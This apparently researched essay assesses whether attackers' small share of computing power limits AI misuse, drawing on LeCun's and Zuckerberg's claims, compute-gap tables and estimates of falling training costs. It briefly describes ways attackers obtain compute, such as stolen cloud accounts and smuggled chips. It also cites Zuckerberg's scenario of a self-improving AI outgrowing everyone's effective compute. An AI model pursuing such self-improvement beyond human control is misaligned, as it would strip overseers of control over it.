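# Compute-scale arguments against AI risk: what orders of magnitude imply for harm

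## What is the argument that an attacker has too little compute to matter?

The compute-scale argument is that an attacker has thousands or millions of times less computing power than the leading artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories and large governments, and therefore cannot do much harm. "Attacker" here means a criminal, terrorist group or hostile state that misuses AI, or an AI system that nobody controls and that acts against human interests. People in the industry make the argument mostly when they defend the free release of AI models. It also bears on how closely governments need to watch small AI projects.

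### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured in money, chips or arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. People usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The totals are so large that we compare them by order of magnitude, or factor of ten. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that training AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP. The gap is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

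AI models use compute for training and for inference. A model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The developer uses this compute once, to build the model. Inference is running the finished model, which takes more compute every time someone does it. A shortage of training compute limits which models an attacker can build, while a shortage of inference compute limits how many copies of a model the attacker can run and how long each copy can work on a problem.

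More compute has tended to mean more ability because larger models, trained on more data, make fewer errors. The improvement is regular enough for researchers to fit curves to it, called scaling laws, although practical abilities such as writing working code can appear rather suddenly as the error rate falls. Developers responded by using more compute, and the amount used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra compute at the time of use (inference), which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. The report also estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds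 of millions of dollars.

Few people need to pay for training, because some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Users of these models pay only for inference. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is a small example that Reuters described as designed for a Mac, or for a PC with a single graphics card. A company that keeps its weights private sells access over the internet, and can watch what customers do and cut them off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Much of the dispute over the compute argument is about whether these releases are safe.

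### The argument in steps

Its proponents usually put the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Compute buys ability. Training compute buys better models, and inference compute buys more work from them.
2. An attacker has orders of magnitude less compute than the leading laboratories, companies and governments.
3. To do great harm with AI, an attacker must obtain a dangerous ability, use it as often as the harm requires, and get past the people defending against it.
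4. An attacker with so little compute will fail in at least one of these tasks.
5. Therefore an attacker with so little compute cannot do great harm with AI.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which combines three claims. The *access claim* is that the attacker has too little compute to obtain a dangerous ability at all. The *volume claim* is that the attacker may obtain the ability but has too little compute to use it often enough to do great harm. The *contest claim* is that defenders with more compute will defeat an attacker who has less, whatever abilities the attacker has obtained.

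The access, volume and contest claims can each be true or false independently of the others. A fraud gang might download an open-weight model good enough to write convincing letters. The access claim is then false for that ability, because the gang didn't have to train a model. If the gang owns only two graphics cards, it still can't hold a million conversations a day, so the volume claim may still be true. If it then rents or steals more chips, the outcome depends on the contest claim, that is, on whether banks and email providers running far more hardware can catch the letters.

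The volume claim does not apply to a harm that takes only one successful attempt. A threshold harm needs only a fixed level of ability, however much more ability others have. The access claim matters a great deal for threshold harms, because an attacker who reaches the threshold keeps that ability even if defenders are further ahead.

Unlike the other two claims, the contest claim holds only if the large actors use their compute for defense in time and the attack is of a kind that more AI work can stop.

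### LeCun's versions

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the most concrete version of the access claim in December 2023. Asked about terrorists exploiting openly released models, he said they would need 2,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) somewhere nobody could detect them, as well as money and talent. According to Business Insider's report on the *Wired* interview, he added that not even China had the means, because of the American embargo on AI chips. LeCun did not specify whether the 2,000 chips were for training a model or running one, so his remark could also be a volume claim.

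An earlier version of the contest claim relied on the number of AIs rather than their compute. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, its co-founder Sam Altman argued that most humans are good and jointly contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors," as quoted in Elektor. LeCun brought in computing resources a few weeks later, in a Facebook post that he tagged as not really serious. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post. LeCun wrote that if someone built a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialized AI solely to destroy it. The specialized AI would win because its opponent would also have to spend resources on taking over the world. LeCun assumed that both sides had the same computational resources, so the advantage came from specialization rather than scale.

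By 2023, LeCun was arguing that good people would have more powerful AI than bad actors. In an interview with The Hub (2023), recorded before a public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, he accepted that bad actors might have powerful AI, but described the good people as "considerably more numerous and well-funded." His example was content moderation, where social media companies already used AI on a large scale to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He did not mention compute, although funding can buy it.

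LeCun repeated the point to TIME in January 2024, describing the contest as "my good AI against your bad AI." He said that smarter, good AIs would take down both systems that misbehave through bad design and those made harmful on purpose, much as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of freely available AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons despite the legal monopoly of the police. He expected that opening the technology as widely as possible would speed up progress, and that the bad actors would always trail behind.

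### Zuckerberg's letter and essay

The best-known statement of this argument in terms of compute comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In July 2024 he published a letter alongside a new set of Llama models, Meta's open-weight family at the time. In the letter, TIME reported, he distinguished unintentional harm from deliberate misuse. He argued that open systems help prevent unintentional harm because more people can inspect and fix them. As for misuse, he wrote that as long as everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute."

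Zuckerberg is making a contest claim and deliberately gives up the access claim. He assumes that the attacker has roughly the same model as everyone else, and sees open release as the way to bring that about. The defenders' remaining advantage is the amount of inference they can run. LeCun's remark about 2,000 hidden GPUs reassures people who fear that an attacker cannot be kept from a dangerous ability, while Zuckerberg's letter addresses people who assume that the attacker already has it.

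Zuckerberg's current statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, in which he says he wants to distribute superintelligence, AI beyond human capacity, to everyone. The section on misuse starts with an analogy to a free society, where people have tools that can do harm but the police and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. With AI, he writes, the defenders "will also have more compute," and so will get much more intelligence out of the same models. He adds that in some cases they will have better models too, but he puts little weight on this advantage, and elsewhere in the essay he writes that competitors copy innovations within months.

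After this prediction, Zuckerberg writes that the general pattern is that society "ensures" that the defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources." This could describe what free societies do or prescribe what they have to do. On the second reading, the argument is that wide release is safe if society keeps the defenders ahead, and someone has to make sure it does.

The rest of the essay favors the conditional reading, because Zuckerberg proposes ways to keep the defenders ahead, and much of this would be unnecessary if having more compute were enough by itself. He wants AI companies to commit engineers to hardening critical infrastructure and to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems. He wants governments to receive intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, so that they can find and patch weaknesses before the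 public has the finished version. He also supports continued export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign laboratories.

He does not rely on compute alone. For biological and chemical weapons, he relies mainly on controls on the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, and on faster development of cures. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem. He concedes that there is little precedent to go on, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear.

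The essay also contains a second idea, which is easy to confuse with the contest claim. Zuckerberg asks the reader to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and then that everyone has one. The first world is unjust, and the second is fairer than today's. In this example, safety depends on many parties of similar strength checking one another, whereas in the passage on misuse it depends on defenders always having more resources than attackers. He wants individuals to have the powerful tools, but he also wants the state to get early access and greater resources without delaying anyone else's use.

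Zuckerberg himself doubts that raw compute is the right comparison when the attacker is an AI system. He writes that a system that improved its own efficiency could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of computing capacity. It might then command more *effective compute* (raw training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and data) than everyone else combined, while running on a fraction of the world's compute. He hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at around the same time, and that they will build enough capacity to keep most of it working on goals that people set.

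### The scholarly form, and the appeal

Pilz and colleagues give the reasoning that the shorter statements leave out. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested in training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. As both improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps large investors too.

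If everyone shares in the improvements, the largest investors reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones, and are still ahead when smaller actors reach it. In the meantime they can prepare, perhaps by using a stronger model to find software flaws before a weaker model can exploit them. Even where better performance is no longer useful, they can run more copies of a model, or faster ones. This is the strongest form of the contest claim, because it accepts that dangerous abilities spread and still gives defenders ways to respond. Pilz and colleagues say only that large investors "may" be able to defend in this way, and they make an exception for fields that favor the attacker, with biotechnology as their main example.

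The argument is appealing partly because some security does depend on attackers having too little compute. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. Testing them all at a billion billion keys per second would take around ten trillion years, and each additional bit doubles the work. Unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut, the defender can publish the whole encryption method without making it less secure. Bitcoin is closer to a direct contest of computing power between attacker and defender. To rewrite old payments, an attacker has to out-compute the rest of the network, and one with well under half of the total computing power will usually fall further behind with every new batch of transactions.

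The argument also appeals because the compute gap is real. A project costing hundreds of millions of dollars is out of reach for nearly every criminal gang and terrorist group, and for most companies. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the attacker, since a state with its own data centers has many orders of magnitude more compute than a fraudster with one graphics card.

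## How large is the compute gap, and how fast is capacity growing?

The largest known AI data center has about 190,000 times the computing capacity of one eight-chip server, a gap of 5.3 orders of magnitude. The data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, according to estimates in *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Comparing budgets, companies or training runs instead of machines can shrink the gap by two orders of magnitude or widen it by one.

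### A ladder of capacities

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates chips in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (low-precision arithmetic that is good enough for much AI work) by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10^15. Google's TPUv7, for example, rates 2.3. Real performance can differ from these ratings, particularly for less powerful chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, rates about 0.4 based on Nvidia's specifications, but it has 32 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80, so many large models don't fit on it.

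We can use rental prices to convert capacity into dollars a year. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, one H100 costs about $24,000 a year. The small state in the table is hypothetical and spends $100 million a year. The Chinese site is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives its capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents.

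| Who or what | H100-equivalents | Rent for a year | Gap to the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 0.4 | $10,000 | 3.8 million (6.6 orders of magnitude) |
| One eight-chip server | 8 | $190,000 | 190,000 (5.3) |
| Criminal group with $1 million a year | 42 | $1 million | 36,000 (4.6) |
| Small state with $100 million a year | 4,200 | $100 million | 360 (2.6) |
| One of China's largest sites | 81,000 | $1.9 billion | 19 (1.3) |
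| Largest site, November 2026 | 1.5 million | $36 billion | 1 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.7 million | $42 billion | about level |

Rental prices are only a common yardstick. A gaming card is a one-time purchase of a few thousand dollars, and the largest users negotiate their own prices or build their own data centers. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Buying also suits an attacker who plans to keep the chips for several years. A single H100 sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026*, so a million dollars would buy roughly 30 to 40 of them, not counting servers and electricity.

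States are the hardest actors to place on the ladder because the compute within their borders may not be theirs to use. Epoch's list of large sites includes one at Sines in Portugal, with about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, but Microsoft uses it, and the Portuguese government may have no claim on it. Large states are also hard to place. About 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but companies own most of the American chips. Google alone owned around a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025. When Zuckerberg writes that governments will have more compute than bad actors, he is largely counting on compute that governments would have to rent, requisition or ask for.

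Errors in the estimates affect the gap much less than the choice of what to compare does. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, put the site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, which makes the gap to an eight-chip server 5.1 orders of magnitude instead of 5.3.

### One site, one company, one training run

The gap in budgets is somewhat smaller than the gap between a server and a site. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 40,000 times the budget of a group with $1 million a year, a gap of 4.6 orders of magnitude.

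Companies usually have chips at many sites, and they don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers was using in December 2025. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million (with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million), Anthropic about 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, which is 2.5 million times the capacity of a server with eight H100s, or 6.4 orders of magnitude more.

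A single training run is a better comparison for the access claim. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An eight-chip server running at 40% of its peak rate, which is fairly typical for training, does 8 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. This is 2,500 times less than Grok 4 took, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. The criminal group's 42 chips would do about 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is 500 times less than Grok 4 took and about a tenth of the minimum estimate for GPT-4. The gap is smaller here because the attacker can spend a whole year on one model, while a laboratory divides its chips between many experiments, several models and its customers.

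In a contest with attackers, the whole compute gap counts in defenders' favor only if they take chips away from other work, such as serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference, which served around a billion users. That is one H100 for every 1,150 users, so a group with 42 H100s has as much compute as OpenAI devotes to serving 48,000 people. A bank or a hospital starts with only its own small share of defenders' compute.

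### Where attackers get compute

The simplest way to get compute is to rent it. IntuitionLabs, which compares providers' prices, lists a server with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour from Amazon's cloud service. The smaller provider Lambda charges $3.99 per chip-hour, or about $32 an hour for eight. Because renters pay by the hour, a small budget can buy a lot of compute for a short time. At $2.74 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys about 365,000 chip-hours. The criminal group could use that to rent 42 chips for a year or 15,000 for a single day. For that day, the largest site would have 100 times as much compute as the group.

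Few providers have 15,000 idle chips, and one that did would probably check who the customer was. Chips were also in short supply in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices rose 40% as demand grew for Anthropic's models and for open-weight models. A shortage affects small renters most because the big laboratories reserve capacity years ahead.

An attacker who steals a company's cloud account doesn't pay for the servers they use. If they started a hundred of Amazon's eight-chip servers on a Friday evening, they would have 800 H100s until the owner noticed, and would run up a bill of about $264,000 over 48 hours. Cloud companies limit how many servers each account can start, so a thief would gain far more from an AI company's account than from a restaurant's.

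Some attackers have bought resold access to a model, so they didn't need their own chips. The seller passes the buyer's requests through accounts with an AI company, which may be stolen or opened under false names, and the company's data centers run the model. Comparing the attacker's hardware with the company's therefore doesn't show how much compute the attacker has, which depends on how much the accounts allow before the company closes them.

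Criminals have long hijacked computers for their processing power, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Ten thousand home computers with top gaming cards would in theory provide 4,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the small state in the table. But most hijacked machines have much weaker chips, and the slow connections between them make them poor at training a large model or running one that must be split between machines. They suit work that divides into many small, separate jobs, such as writing messages with a model that fits on one card.

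People can also pool their computers voluntarily. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, reached about 10^18 operations a second in 2020, when many people joined to help study the coronavirus. These were 32-bit operations, which an H100 does much more slowly than 8-bit ones, so the project matched very roughly 15,000 H100s. An attacker would find it hard to recruit so many volunteers openly, and Folding@home's work came in small, separate jobs.

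Smuggling can supply much larger amounts, at least to buyers in a large country. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch used two methods. In the first, it added up the alleged diversions of exported chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10% and 80% of the total. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

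Individual cases vary enormously in size. One college student allegedly carried six older chips, equivalent in computing power to about two H100s. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, which Epoch estimates at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Much of this remains unproven in court, and some of the chips may not have reached China.

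These cases weaken LeCun's remark that terrorists would need 2,000 hidden GPUs and that even China lacked the means. One Chinese seller told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips. Running them in secret is a separate problem, because 2,000 H100s and their cooling draw two to three megawatts, about as much as 2,000 American homes. A terrorist cell would struggle to hide that much power use, but a company on an industrial estate wouldn't need to. The known smuggling supplied Chinese companies rather than terrorists.

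### What the growth rates measure

Estimates of annual growth in AI compute range from 2.5x to 5x, mainly because they measure different things. All figures in this table are from Epoch.

| Quantity | Growth per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs | 5× | FLOP used to train one model |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6× | Ability to run AI agents, over the latest year |
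| OpenAI's capacity | about 4× | Chips in use by one company, 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest single site | about 3.3× | Record capacity at one location since August 2024 |
| World's stock | about 3× | All AI chips sold so far, during 2025 |
| Chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | New capacity only, since 2024 |

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown at a steady rate since 2020, probably 4 to 6 times a year, for a total increase of about 10,000 times. Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023. Together these give growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the observed trend. A laboratory that stopped increasing its budget would lose most of this growth.

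The figure for chips sold is the easiest to misread because it counts only new chips, and the total stock of chips can grow faster or slower than sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

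Agentic inference capacity is how much work the world's chips can do running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. It grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's inference index counts a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic, and agents need a lot of both memory and connections. The H100-equivalent therefore understates how quickly the owners of the newest hardware are gaining capacity to run agents. It also overstates the capacity of the gaming card at the bottom of the ladder, which has little memory and no fast links to other cards.

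Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's has roughly tripled each year. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centers, has grown more slowly, at about 70% a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their AI capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and noted that part of it pays for leases and power contracts rather than chips that are running today.

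Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their compute faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of the total. In a simple example from Epoch, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is 20% × (4/3)^t, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level that Epoch expects to be around $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. The gap between the leaders and everyone else may therefore widen more slowly in the 2030s than it does now.

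### A shrinking share can still be a growing amount

Small actors gain compute even when they aren't catching up to the leaders. Suppose an attacker had one millionth of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, or 20 H100-equivalents. If the stock triples every year and the attacker's share stays the same, the attacker will have 60 after one year and 180 after two, enough to run nine times as many copies of the same model.

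An attacker with a fixed budget gains compute but still falls further behind. At the recent trend of 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, a fixed budget buys 3.3 times as much compute after three years (1.49^3). If the world's stock triples annually over the same period, the attacker's share falls to about an eighth of what it was, because (1.49/3)^3 is 0.12. Against a laboratory that quadruples its compute every year, the gap widens by 0.43 orders of magnitude a year. The widening gap supports the contest claim, which concerns the ratio of attackers' compute to defenders'. It doesn't support the volume claim, which concerns the amount of compute attackers have, because that amount is rising.

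The trend in performance per dollar is an average over what buyers spent on new chips. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, however, found that the median advertised rental price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The price for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and only the oldest chips became cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changed over those two years, and the newest chips do more work per hour, so the figures don't show that compute as a whole became more expensive. They do suggest that an attacker who rented the same kind of chip throughout gained little or nothing from the trend in performance per dollar.

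Even if prices follow the trend, hardware improvements alone would take almost six years to let a fixed budget buy ten times as much compute. An attacker with four orders of magnitude too little compute for some dangerous ability would wait more than twenty years for chips to close the gap. The wait is much shorter if the compute needed for that ability also falls.

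## How fast does the compute needed for a fixed capability fall?

The training compute needed to reach a given capability has probably been falling by a factor of about 10 a year, although the plausible range is 2 to well over 50. If that continues, and chips keep improving as they have since 2023, a capability that costs a billion dollars to train today will cost $100,000 in about three and a half years. With better chips alone, that would take 23 years. Running a model of a given capability has also become cheaper, by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year.

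### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The *fixed-capability cost* is the compute or money needed to reach a given level of ability, tracked over time. Three rates are relevant to it, each measured in a different unit.

| Rate | Unit | Yearly change | Includes better chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | Operations per dollar | 1.49 times more | Measures only this |
| Training compute for a fixed ability | FLOP | 3 to 60 times less | No |
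| Running price for a fixed ability | Dollars per task | 5 to 13 times less | Yes |

The dollar cost of training falls at the training rate multiplied by the hardware rate. If better methods cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 10, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as many FLOP, the cost falls by a factor of about 15. Prices for running a model are already in dollars and fall partly because chips get better, so multiplying their rate of decline by 1.49 would count the chip improvements twice.

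Multiplying the fall in running prices by the fall in training compute would also be a mistake, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute saves about one order of magnitude of inference compute. Some of the drop in running prices therefore comes from extra training, and an attacker who wanted to train such a model would need the compute for it.

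Epoch AI derives the hardware rate from the peak performance and inflation-adjusted price of the chips sold in each quarter, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. A longer comparison, over nine years, gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times as much work, so a dollar buys 37 times as much, an increase by a factor of 1.49 each year. An attacker may do a little worse, because Epoch's average includes Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers, and outsiders can't buy at that price.

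### Two ways to measure progress in training

Better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Researchers call this algorithmic progress or software progress, but they use both terms for two different things. One is how much further the leading laboratories get with a given amount of compute. The other is catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has reached it. An attacker who is behind benefits from catch-up, which is probably the faster of the two because latecomers know the ability is achievable and can often train on the output of existing models.

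The simpler way to measure catch-up is to pick a test score and find each model that reached it with less training compute than any model before. We then plot these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and, as a check, compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP for each weight the model uses and each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8.6 × 10^24 with an allowance for later stages of training. Seven and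 a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on most tests after training with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh of the larger figure. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 47 in a year.

The newer model did better partly by working through each problem at greater length. It produced about 60 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one, an 11-fold increase, even though the newer model cost one-eleventh as much to train.

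The other way to measure progress is to fit a statistical model of score, compute and date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, writes a model's capability as C = k log F + b, where F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. The constant k determines how much capability a given increase in compute adds. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models in the same family, which share methods but differ in compute. They then worked out b for other models and measured how quickly it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the logarithm of the compute needed for a fixed C falls by Δb/k.

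The answer depends heavily on k, which measures how much a model's score rises with compute. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to the score, and that better methods also add 10 points a year. The compute needed for a fixed score then falls tenfold each year. If ten times as much compute adds only 5 points, the same improvement in methods cuts the compute needed a hundredfold each year. Ho and colleagues estimated k from just 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama.

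### The older estimate of three times a year

For a long time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 3 a year. This estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu had found a similar rate for image recognition, with compute halving every nine months.

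The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 paper's estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. We should treat that range as a historical estimate because the paper counts only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later refinements behind much of the progress since 2023, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. A recalculation with updated data also widened the range to a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year, although the central estimate stayed at 3.

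### Scher's estimate and the objections to it

Scher's data covers models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten tests. He fitted a trend line for the compute needed to reach each of twelve score levels. The median drop in compute was a factor of 16 a year. The average drop, weighted toward the levels he trusted more, was a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60.

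Eight of the twelve individual lines fall by factors of between about 6 and 26 a year, and the other four by 2, 70, 210 and 30,000. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute to train. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored at the same level after using far less. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. Claude's developers were more efficient than Grok's, so the line's slope reflects a difference between two companies rather than progress over time. Similarly, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Continued for a year, that rate would give a factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

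In the comments on the post, one critic argued that wasteful models like these drove the result. He wrote that it is easy to catch up with a model whose developer used extra compute to make up for poor methods, and that doing so is weak evidence about catching up with the best laboratories. Scher reran the analysis without the two models the critic had named, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that he had been wrong about Llama, but still thought the drop in the average was large for the removal of what was really one data point.

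He also objected to how much the answer depended on choices that shouldn't matter. With only the most certain compute estimates, Scher's individual trend lines ranged from 1.2 to 19,400 times a year, with a median of 13 times a year. Using every available estimate raised the top of the range to more than 10^16. Scher agreed that nobody could be confident in a particular number, but said that most of the results, including those at the low end, were above the 3 times a year he had previously believed.

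Scher also had to leave out models such as OpenAI's o1, because many companies don't publish enough to estimate their training compute. o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, which would have made that line less steep.

They disagreed more deeply about reasoning models, which spend extra inference compute on each answer. The critic thought that training compute was a good measure of cost only while models were cheap to run, and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. Scher answered that reasoning training was progress like any other. He also argued that running costs rarely matter for dangerous uses, and cited a study in which a working software exploit cost about $24. He is right about abilities that an attacker needs only a few times, but the critic's concern is serious for an attack that takes millions of attempts, because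 a model that is cheap to train may be too expensive to run that often.

Scher considered other studies alongside his headline result and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability probably falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic thought 20 was too high for true catch-up progress but agreed that 3 was too low.

### How the forecast came out

Scher made a checkable forecast based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on September 29, 2025. The model had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic forecast about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The critic's central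 figure implies a 12.7-fold fall in a year, compared with Scher's 20-fold, so their forecasts were closer than their argument suggests.

Nobody can now settle the forecast on its original terms, because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests with harder ones, which changed what a score of 65 means. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored only 51 on version 4.0. The index has since reached version 5.0, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

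Epoch AI's index, which also combines many tests, allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144. By February 2026 a much smaller model from Alibaba had matched it, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The Alibaba model uses about 3 billion weights at a time. If it trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 did, the rule of thumb gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of what DeepSeek's model took. With twice as many tokens, it would be a sixth. The compute would exceed the top of Scher's interval only if Alibaba had used more than 100 trillion tokens, and the top of the critic's only if it had used more than 55 trillion.

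Both intervals therefore probably held, and the compute needed for this level seems to have fallen by a factor of roughly 6 to 12 in five months. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the compute for post-training and for any larger model that helped produce the training data.

### A best guess of ten times a year

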